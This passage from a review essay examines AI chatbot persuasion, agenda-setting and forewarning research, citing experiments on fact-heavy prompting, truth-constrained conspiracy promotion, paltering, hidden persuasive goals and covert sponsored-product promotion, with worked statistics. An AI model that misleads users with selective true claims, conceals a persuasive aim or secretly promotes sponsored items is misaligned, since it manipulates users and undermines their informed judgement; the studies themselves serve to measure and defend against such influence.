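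The benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. New information explains this more easily than a change in how readers weighed what they already knew, because people who already know the benefits have less to learn from reading about them. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern in attitudes after the harm summaries, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The effect still deserves attention because it came from a few sentences that nobody had to engage with, and many people see such summaries.

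### Facts against moral reframing

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared persuasion strategies. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. One was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others were instructions to supply plenty of facts and evidence, to tell stories, to draw out the user's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or to connect the position with the user's core moral values (moral reframing). Moral reframing is a kind of emphasis framing. An advocate might present environmental protection to a conservative as a matter of purity or patriotism.

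The information prompt worked best, moving attitudes by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which specified no strategy. Moral reframing, which matches arguments to people's values, and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Prompts that produced more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, with each additional claim associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change.

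The information prompt reduced accuracy. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model prompted to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones.

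Tailoring did little in the same experiments. Giving models information about the user, such as their initial attitude and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points. Under the expectancy-value model, a tailored message should do well because it can address whatever a person already weights heavily. Lisa Argyle and colleagues had tested this in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). AI messages changed people's attitudes, but messages customised to the reader were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. Noels and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on targeted political messages from GPT-4 with much the same result. Argyle and colleagues also found little benefit from letting people talk with the model, but in the much larger *Levers* experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a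 written message.

The advantage of facts may be limited to changing attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions. In the first of its two experiments, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other prompts, but was no better at getting signatures. In the second, it was the least effective of eight strategies, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, while a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who already supports nuclear disarmament, for example, doesn't need to be convinced of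 it but may need a reason to act now or a plan for doing so.

### Whether selecting facts counts as framing

One reading of the *Levers* results is that framing theory failed. Moral reframing has a substantial research literature behind it, but an instruction to use many facts was much more persuasive. If framing means only changing how much weight people give to what they already believe, this is a setback for at least one framing technique in political conversations with chatbots.

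But the prompts didn't hold the facts constant. A model that uses its turns to connect a policy with someone's moral values has less room for evidence, so the comparison was partly a test of how many facts each model gave. Reframing might still make a conversation that already contained 25 facts more persuasive. A fair test would give two models the same list of facts and let only one connect them with the user's values.

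The larger objection is that selecting facts is itself framing, on Entman's definition. A model arguing for the runway could supply 25 true claims about jobs, trade and investment and never mention noise. The resident would be better informed about one side, but she would give no weight to a noise problem she had never considered. On this reading, the information prompt is an unusually effective way of framing.

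That defence leaves the theory unable to predict anything, because every persuasive message selects facts. If all selection counts as framing, no experiment could show that information persuades more than framing does. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar's complaint about the term applies here in full. It is more useful to measure selection separately. Researchers could fix the number of claims at 20, all of them true, and vary how many favour each side. If a conversation with 20 favourable claims changed attitudes much more than one with ten on each side, selection would explain much of the effect. If the two had similar effects, something else about information-rich conversation would be responsible, such as an impression of expertise. The *Levers* experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because all the persuasive models argued for one side.

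### What a truthfulness rule catches

If AI persuasion depends on facts, requiring those facts to be true seems like an obvious safeguard. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such a requirement in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. In their third experiment, they also instructed the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

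| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at arguing against them. The instruction reduced the effect of promoting them by almost two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them about the same.

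The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the drop. In the others, promotion raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the refusals, but based on these figures, weaker arguments appear to account for slightly more than half of it. This split is rough because the model may have complied more often when more true material supported the theory.

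Emphasis may explain the remaining 4.6 points. A model that can't invent evidence can still pick out suggestive facts, leave out context or place two true statements side by side so that they imply something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, an existing term for misleading people with true statements. Even without the truthfulness instruction, the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by 10.7 points with the modified model and 11.5 with the standard one, close to the overall averages. Removing false sentences therefore can't fully explain why the instruction worked. The instruction may also have led the model to include facts that weakened its case, which a filter that deletes false claims would not do.

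In a second conversation, a model told people that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. This more than reversed the effect, and in the first experiment belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The two messages competed on unequal terms, because the correction came last and revealed that the first speaker had lied. Someone who has heard only true but selective claims can't be corrected in the same way, because there is no false claim to retract and the corrector has to supply what was left out.

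Conspiracy theories are also a favourable case for a truthfulness rule. The fact-checking model that Costello and colleagues used rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so a truthful advocate of them soon runs out of facts to cite. Advocates and opponents of higher defence spending both have plenty of accurate facts, and no fact-check can settle how to weigh deterrence against schools. Here a truthfulness rule should stop the invented statistics that appeared under the information prompt in the *Levers* experiments, but it would probably leave most of the persuasion in place. Running that prompt again with the truthfulness instruction would show how much remains.

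A checker has to compare many whole replies to find selective emphasis, as with mixed survival and death rates. For the runway, the checker could list the main considerations on each side and count how often each one appears in a model's replies to a neutral question. If jobs appear in 95% of replies and noise in 20%, the model has a slant even if every sentence is accurate. The result depends on who writes the list, because an airport operator and a residents' group would choose different considerations.

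## Agenda-setting: which issues people come to think important

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues come to seem more important than others. It comes before framing, because someone has to bring up a runway before a chatbot can slant an answer about it by stressing jobs over noise.

McCombs and Shaw chose undecided voters for their 1968 Chapel Hill study because they expected them to be most open to campaign coverage. They sorted the voters' concerns into five issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. They also measured how prominently nine news outlets covered these issues. The correlation between the main coverage and the voters' concerns was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw suggested that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from how much information a story contains and where it is placed.

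This correlation compares two lists of totals. If 40 voters name only foreign policy and 25 name only crime, the totals can match the newspapers closely even though no voter shares the newspapers' priorities. Later comparisons have mostly found correlations of 0.5 or more, which is still substantial.

Researchers later extended the idea to a second level, the attributes of issues. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe this extension as a move towards the study of framing. Frequent coverage makes a candidate prominent, and if most of the stories mention her age, her age becomes prominent too. For an issue such as the runway, the second level is hard to tell apart from emphasis framing.

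The first level can also lead to priming, in which people judge their leaders by the issues that have become salient. Suppose a voter thinks the president has handled a foreign crisis well and the economy badly. After a month of news about the crisis, she may rate him more highly overall, although she hasn't changed her mind about his record on either issue.

### From correlation to cause

The Chapel Hill correlation could arise even if the news had no influence on readers. Editors might cover crime because their readers already worry about it, or a rise in burglaries might alarm both. Tracking coverage and opinion over time helps show which changed first, but an event such as a war can produce headlines and worry at the same time.

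The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press was "stunningly successful" in telling people what to think about. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) judged that this overstated the evidence of the time. To get better evidence, they recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, who came to Yale on four consecutive days to watch what they believed was the previous evening's newscast. The researchers had removed some stories and inserted others from an archive. Participants rated the importance of several national problems before the first broadcast and again 24 hours after the last.

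In the first experiment, 13 people saw a total of 18 minutes about weaknesses in American defences, and 15 saw nothing on the subject. Defence rose from sixth to second among eight problems for the first group and did not move for the second. The difference in ratings was more modest, about 1.7 points on an index from 4 to 20 after adjusting for where people had started, so the problems in the middle of the list must have had similar ratings.

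A second experiment with 44 people had similar results for defence, which rose from sixth to fourth, and for pollution, which rose from fifth to second. Stories about inflation had no effect, but participants had rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 before they saw any.

Iyengar and colleagues also tested priming, by correlating people's ratings of President Jimmy Carter on a problem with their ratings of his overall performance.

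| Problem | Correlation when the news emphasised it | Correlation when the news neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence, second experiment | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction. But the groups were so small that only the defence result in the second experiment is larger than chance would readily produce, with a z of about 2.2. In the first experiment, the pattern reversed when people rated Carter's competence instead of his performance. The researchers assigned whole viewing sessions, not individuals, to conditions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of participants suggests. *News That Matters*, by Iyengar and Kinder, later supported the case with more experiments of this kind and opinion surveys.

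Participants who remembered more of the stories were no more likely to raise their rating of a problem's importance. Objecting to the stories seemed to reduce their influence. The more objections participants listed, the less their priorities changed (a correlation of −0.40), and people who knew more about politics objected more.

Headlines alone may be enough to change which issues people think important. Bryanov (2023), in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, showed participants screenshots of a Google News feed with 24 headlines that they couldn't open. Six of the headlines concerned either abortion or drug abuse, and the other issue was absent. When participants then named the most important issues facing the nation, the issue in the headlines gained importance. A second test used AI regulation and cybersecurity. Both issues appeared in the feed and only their positions changed, which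 had no significant overall effect. Leaving an issue out may therefore matter more than putting it lower down, although the two tests are hard to compare because they used different issues. Participants also took more notice of headlines labelled "top stories" than of headlines that other users had supposedly chosen.

### Whether a chatbot can set an agenda

Newspaper editors pick the subjects and print the same front page for everyone. With a chatbot, the user usually picks the subject, nobody else sees the answer, and another user may get a different one.

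There is a good case that this weakens agenda-setting. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the typical user as someone with an informational, textual or procedural problem, and predicts that most political use will be practical. A tenant who asks how to appeal against an eviction is already thinking about housing. She also doesn't see a new story about defence every evening, as the viewers in New Haven did. And if private conversations shift people's priorities in many different directions, the public's overall priorities may change little.

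The opposing argument is that AI systems now set the agenda within their answers. When someone asks what the main issues in an election are, the system determines which issues to list, in what order, and which subject to offer next. Even a narrow question leaves some room for this. A reply about whether to buy a flat might bring in interest rates, planning law or immigration. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a newspaper reader at least sees the headlines she skips, while someone given a list of five issues cannot tell from the list that a sixth was left out.

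Priming might also take fewer steps with an AI model than with television. If a resident asks how well the mayor has done, the model has to organise its reply around some set of issues, perhaps housing, transport and crime, so she gets the standards for judging the mayor along with the evidence. A television viewer has to take the standard from the news and apply it herself when she judges the president.

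Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different questions. A chatbot has little power over the agenda of someone who wants a form filled in, but it may have a lot when someone asks what matters. The total effect depends on how often people ask open questions and whether they get similar lists. If millions of people are given the same five issues, they share an agenda even though their conversations are private.

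### What chatbots list

The most direct evidence on those lists comes from Norway's 2025 election. A 2026 study by Stefan Geiß compared the issues, candidates and parties in chatbot answers with those in search results and on news websites. With ordinary queries, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news did. They differed mainly in giving the major parties roughly equal attention, whereas the news media concentrated on the larger ones. When the queries included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties.

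A chatbot can pass on the news agenda to people who don't follow the news, or it can give each user an agenda based on what they have said about themselves. Geiß warns that personalized agendas could lead users into self-reinforcing partisan selection. He also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that the current impact was low, because few people used chatbots and those who did mostly wrote conventional prompts. That conclusion is about how many people receive unusual lists of issues, and it could soon be out of date as more people use chatbots and chatbots remember more about them.

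A chatbot's choice of issues also depends on the search tool behind it. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, ran about 80 American queries through GPT-4o with two different news search tools. Left-leaning outlets supplied 72% of the articles with one tool and 35% with the other. They also found that both a GPT-4o news search and Google News returned less relevant articles about low-income countries on every issue. They measured slant and relevance, not which issues come first, but a chatbot that answers from search results is unlikely to mention an issue if the search finds nothing about it.

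### What users come to think important

Agenda-setting requires both that an answer list certain issues and that the user's own priorities change as a result. There is much less evidence about the change in priorities.

*Hey Google, What is in the News?* (Resendez and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands over seven days in October 2021. They got their news mainly from Google Assistant (112 people), Facebook (126) or the website of NOS, the public broadcaster (114). Each day they listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers then checked how many of these were among the most common answers that day.

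Resendez and colleagues expected the website's users to agree most, Facebook's least, and the assistant's to fall in between. But the assistant's users tended to agree least, and the other two groups did not differ significantly. One explanation is that a personalised voice assistant gives people less of a shared picture of the news. But the researchers grouped people by the channel they already used, so people with unusual interests may have been more likely to get their news from a smart speaker. The survey also didn't compare users' answers with the news they had received from each channel. And the Google Assistant of 2021 played news from existing outlets, whereas today's chatbots write their own summaries. The result is a reason to run an experiment, but it is only weak evidence of how a language model affects its users' priorities.

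Jaidka and Furniturewala had people use a language model, but did not measure whether it changed which issues they thought important. Their 922 participants in the United States and India answered questions about the news with a chatbot tutor that could draw on a set of articles. One question asked which topic was predicted to be a significant factor for voters in the 2024 election, and the correct answer was climate change. A participant who learns this learns about other people's priorities. To find out whether it affected her own, the researchers would also have had to ask how important she considered climate change.

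The closest randomised evidence concerns values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans gave written advice on other people's real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Some first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The control group read a fixed set of considerations generated by the same models.

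After the conversations, people gave more priority to personal values, particularly achievement and power, relative to social values such as tradition and concern for others. The difference from the control group was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. This difference had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

This suggests that a conversation can change what people prioritise even when it isn't meant to persuade them. But all three comparisons used the same control group of about 50 people, so an odd result in that group would have affected all of them. Values are also broader than political issues, so someone who puts more weight on achievement while advising a stranger about a job won't necessarily rank taxes above health care. Another reason for caution is that the effect was short-lived, whereas the New Haven viewers'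 priorities were still different a day after the last broadcast.

No one seems to have randomly varied which issues a chatbot raises and then asked people which issues matter most. Researchers could have everyone ask a chatbot the same question about an election, and include housing in the answer for only half of them. If more people in that half named housing as a top issue a day later, while both halves held the same views on housing policy, that would be agenda-setting by the chatbot. Detecting a rise from 20% to 28% with 80% probability would take about 440 people per group. That is easily feasible, since researchers have already run persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of people.

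### Measuring a change in priorities

Suppose a chatbot lists five issues in order of importance, and a user ranks the same five before and after reading the answer.

| Issue | Chatbot's rank | User's rank before | User's rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Health | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Immigration | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Crime | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Climate | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical:

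ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of issues, and d is the difference between an issue's two ranks. Before the answer, the squared differences are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30. After it, they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

The user's priorities have moved a long way towards the chatbot's. Her opinions on rents, hospitals, border controls, sentencing and carbon taxes have not changed, so a test of attitude change would show no change on any issue. But priming could change her vote, because housing has overtaken crime in her ranking.

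One user's ranking is weak evidence, however. Five issues can be put in 120 orders, and eight of those have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the chatbot's list, so a random order would reach that level about one time in 15. Winter, Eyal and Rogers, in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, made a similar complaint about the older research, in which a comparison of seven issues needed a correlation of 0.714 to be statistically significant. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the change over many users.

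Researchers also need to control what the chatbot lists. If it remembers that a user cares about housing and puts housing first, the two rankings will match even if the chatbot hasn't influenced her. The Chapel Hill study had the same causality problem, because editors may follow their readers' priorities. The same remedy applies here. Researchers could randomly give each user one of two lists and check whether her ranking moves closer to the list she saw than to the other.

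A single correlation can hide changes in opposite directions. Winter and colleagues describe a study of the 1976 presidential election that at first found no agenda-setting across 11 issues. Positive correlations for issues remote from daily life had cancelled out negative ones for issues people experience directly. Researchers should therefore also report each issue separately. An open question about the most important problem is also useful, because a fixed list of five issues reminds people of those the chatbot left out.

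The timing of the second ranking also matters. *Explicating the Time Factor in Media Agenda-Setting Research* (2026) criticises researchers for taking their time lags from decade-old guidelines without testing them. Researchers have even less evidence for choosing time lags in chatbot studies, so it would make sense to ask participants to rank the issues again immediately, after a day and after several weeks.

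### Tests that name the issue first

Existing tests of political bias in language models mostly can't detect agenda-setting, because the researchers choose the issue. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the largest example, *IssueBench*, from real conversations with chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about ___", and worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way. Combining these gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 prompts, or about 2.49 million.

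Another model then grades each response on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against. When the issues were worded neutrally, GPT-4o mini took the same position on 180 of the 212 issues in at least half of its responses. On 111 of those 180, the position was clearly in favour or against. Röttger and colleagues also found that eight models had very similar biases, and that on a subset of 20 issues all of them were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republicans.

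This is good evidence about the stance a model takes once a prompt has named the issue. But a model could write balanced essays on all 212 issues and still put immigration at the top of every list of national problems. It would pass IssueBench, and its users might come to see immigration as the most urgent problem. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, has the same limitation because it takes its issues from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Persuasion experiments usually fix the subject too. In the *Levers* studies, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each person one issue and measured attitudes to that issue alone.

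*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) saved two political personas to ChatGPT's memory and asked it the same eight questions for each, including open-ended ones about the problems facing America and the world. Most of the questions allowed only three answers, so the model had to choose.

Researchers could adapt IssueBench in a similar way by keeping the writing templates, replacing the named issue with something like "a problem the next government should deal with", and counting which problems the model picks. Running the same prompts for users with different occupations and political views would show how much the model's choices depend on the user. The counts would show each model's agenda, which researchers could compare with the news, opinion polls and other models' agendas. Researchers would still need human participants to find out whether people adopt a model's agenda.

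## Forewarning and inoculation: whether people can be prepared to resist

Unlike framing and agenda-setting, which are ways of influencing a listener, inoculation prepares the listener to resist. McGuire took the idea from medicine. A vaccine can contain a virus too weak to cause illness but strong enough to make the body produce antibodies. McGuire argued that people who see a weak version of an argument refuted will be better able to resist the strong version later.

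McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. These beliefs were surprisingly easy to weaken. McGuire's explanation was that people had no practice defending them because they had never heard them challenged.

### What an inoculation contains

An inoculation includes a warning to people that someone will attack their attitudes, as *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains. Researchers call this warning the threat.

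Suppose a resident opposes the airport runway. An inoculation might warn her that a campaigner will try to change her mind, probably by promising thousands of new jobs, so that she has a reason to prepare. It would then give her a counterargument by pointing out that most of those jobs would go to staff transferred from another airport.

McGuire contrasted this with a supportive defence, which only gives people more reasons for what they already think, such as further evidence about noise. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) summarises later research as finding that supportive defences are weaker, and that inoculation gives "umbrella protection", meaning that people resist even arguments it didn't mention.

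Several other treatments are easy to confuse with inoculation:

| Treatment | What the resident receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | A notice that she is talking to an AI | Before or during the conversation |
| Forewarning | A notice that the chatbot will try to make her support the runway | Before |
| Inoculation | The forewarning, plus the claim about jobs and its refutation | Before |
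| Technique-based prebunking | A lesson on a tactic, such as quoting fake experts, with harmless examples | Before |
| Debunking | A correction of the claim about jobs | After |

Most researchers count technique-based prebunking as a form of inoculation, because it also combines a warning with a weakened dose. But it teaches people to recognise a tactic and leaves them to answer the argument themselves. In the best-known example, an online game called *Bad News*, players play a producer of misinformation.

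### The evidence from human persuaders

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard meta-analysis of inoculation, by John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010), as finding pooled effects on resistance of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be 9 to 11 points, which is a large effect for something people read before the argument starts.

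Most recent research concerns misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. In 31 of them, researchers measured how credible people found false information, but only 12 reported discernment, which is how well people told false information from true. Without a measure of discernment, a treatment that makes people doubt everything looks like a success.

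Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. Let H be the share of false headlines that a person calls false, and F the share of true headlines that she wrongly calls false. Her ability to discriminate is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and her bias is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means that she leans towards calling things false. In this invented example, two people start out identical and then receive different training:

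| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After training that breeds suspicion | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| After training that improves judgement | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

A researcher who showed both people only false headlines would record the same ten-point improvement. An early reanalysis of inoculation games found that they made people more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, and found that both games and videos consistently improved this ability. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that inoculation does so "without inducing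 response bias".

The larger analysis deserves more weight, although one of its authors, Sander van der Linden, helped create *Bad News*. The benefit can also be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people 0.11 standard deviations better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action. It didn't help them judge true statements or false ones in favour of acting.

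### Spotting a tactic without judging truth better

Recognising a manipulative technique is a different skill from recognising a falsehood. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies with 7,286 participants on inoculation against emotional manipulation. Participants got better at identifying the technique, but no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense, because true stories can be emotional too. An appeal for money after a real earthquake may use the same language as a fraudulent one.

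Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to fix this by adding a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. They taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, drawn from 214,646 fact-checked claims, and let them practise on three examples. Then 749 Americans in five conditions rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written the false claims, so the study tested people against AI-written text, but not against an AI that could reply.

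The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). On claims unfamiliar to participants, the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). Presumably people can judge a claim by its content when they know the subject, but have only its style to go on when they don't. When GPT-4o mini played the participants, the briefing appeared to widen the gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the 0.23 points found with people.

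### Warning people about a persuasive chatbot

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge helps people resist persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that used the information prompt from the *Levers* experiments to argue for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice on the survey page differed.

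Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. After adjustment for the policy and for people's starting attitudes, the difference was 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points either way. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it, but it gave them almost no new information. Even in the group without a label, at least 98% knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

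A third group saw the same label with more information. It stated that "this chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. The disclosure had an estimated protective effect on all 60 policies. Participants saw the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive, which left the disclosure a large effect to reduce.

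A warning can work without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this with 3,208 Americans across two experiments. Participants talked about housing with GPT-4.1, or about one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1%.

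In the second experiment, another group also learned which way the model would argue. This specific warning reduced the change by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23. The 0.27-point difference had a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the specific warning could have been about three points more or less effective than the general one.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned people about political bias instead. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that a government budget works like a household's. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other political side. The strongest version of this warning also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the opposing party. GPT-4.1 then tried to change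 participants' minds in three rounds of conversation.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people got no warning, and by 0.86 when they got the strongest one. The strongest warning reduced the persuasive effect by 0.34 points, or 28%. A milder version without the photograph reduced it by 23%.

### Why a cut of half can look like a quarter

Orchinik and Rand also give figures that seem to contradict their headline. The warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.42 points, which implies a cut of only 24%.

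The mismatch arises because the two averages weight the experiments differently. When researchers pool effects in points, they usually weight each estimate by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. The general warning reduced attitude change by 1.81 points in the first experiment (SE about 0.55) and by 3.23 points in the second (SE about 1.7). The first experiment therefore gets roughly nine-tenths of the weight, and the weighted average is 0.9 × 1.81 + 0.1 × 3.23 = 1.95, close to the published 2.06.

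The average change without a warning has a very wide confidence interval, from 0.50 to 16.34 points. This suggests that attitudes moved much more in some settings than in others, in which case the usual method weights the settings more evenly.

Dividing the average cut in persuasion by the average persuasion without a warning can give a misleading percentage if the two averages weight experiments differently. Suppose that, without a warning, attitudes move by 4 points in one experiment and 14 in another, and that a warning halves both shifts, cutting them by 2 and 7 points. If the first experiment gets nine-tenths of the weight, the average cut is 2.5 points. If both get equal weight, the average shift without a warning is 9 points. Dividing 2.5 by 9 gives 28%, although the warning halved persuasion in both experiments. Orchinik and Rand avoid this problem by calculating a percentage for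 each topic or strategy before averaging.

Their method also has a weakness, because it calculates each percentage by dividing by the control group's change. If that change is large by chance, the warning looks more effective, and the estimate also looks more precise, so it gets more weight. The second experiment had only about 27 people per group on each topic, so the change could easily be large by chance. The pooled percentage has a z-value of 8.3, whereas the separate comparisons had z-values of 3.3, 1.9 and 2.0.

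The design also biases the result in the opposite direction, because the models nearly always argued against the participant's starting position. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the study counts that drift as persuasion. A warning can't remove the drift, so it may have cut real persuasion by more than the percentage suggests. "About half" is still a fair summary, but the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval of 37% to 59%.

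### Persuasion knowledge

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed an explanation for such results in 1994. In their Persuasion Knowledge Model, people gradually learn how others try to influence them, and they reinterpret an attempt when they recognise it. For example, a shopper who learns that a sales assistant earns commission interprets "that coat really suits you" differently.

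This explains why the AI label failed and the disclosure of intent worked. People already knew they were talking to an AI, so only the disclosure gave them new information. Those who saw it scored 0.71 points higher than the label group on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge. They also reported more arguing back in their heads, by 0.49 points, but they weren't significantly angrier. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more, rather than disengaging.

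It is less certain that arguing back came first. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured it after they had measured attitudes, so people might have remembered more objections because they hadn't been persuaded.

The results of a shopping experiment are harder to explain. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot actively promoted them.

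Another group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a reduction of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

This result is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. A simple 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12.5 percentage points to an increase of about 1. People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the chatbot's promotion accounted for about 41 points. A reduction of 12.5 points would be 30% of that, about as much as DiGiuseppe and Robison found, though the interval rules out a reduction of half.

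The effect was probably smaller because the label didn't make people rethink the recommendation. Even with the label, they scored only 35.1% on a measure of how accurately they could name the promoted books. When the researchers later explained the whole scheme, the share who preferred their book to a dollar fell by 5 points in the labelled group, about as much as among people who had received no warning. Persuasion knowledge can't explain the smaller effect. Disclosure adds little when people already recognise an attempt to persuade them, but fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when there was no label.

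The effect of a warning may also depend on which outcome is measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that disclosure changes how people rate AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. Someone choosing a novel may also see no reason to resist, because a sponsored thriller can be as enjoyable as any other, whereas a voter who learns that a chatbot is meant to change her mind about taxes has an opinion to defend.

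These treatments are forewarnings rather than inoculations in McGuire's sense. They warn people about a motive, a bias or a method, but neither present nor answer the arguments the chatbot will use. The reduction of about half is evidence that the threat component can work against an AI speaker, but it doesn't show how much refutation would add.

### No full inoculation before a live conversation

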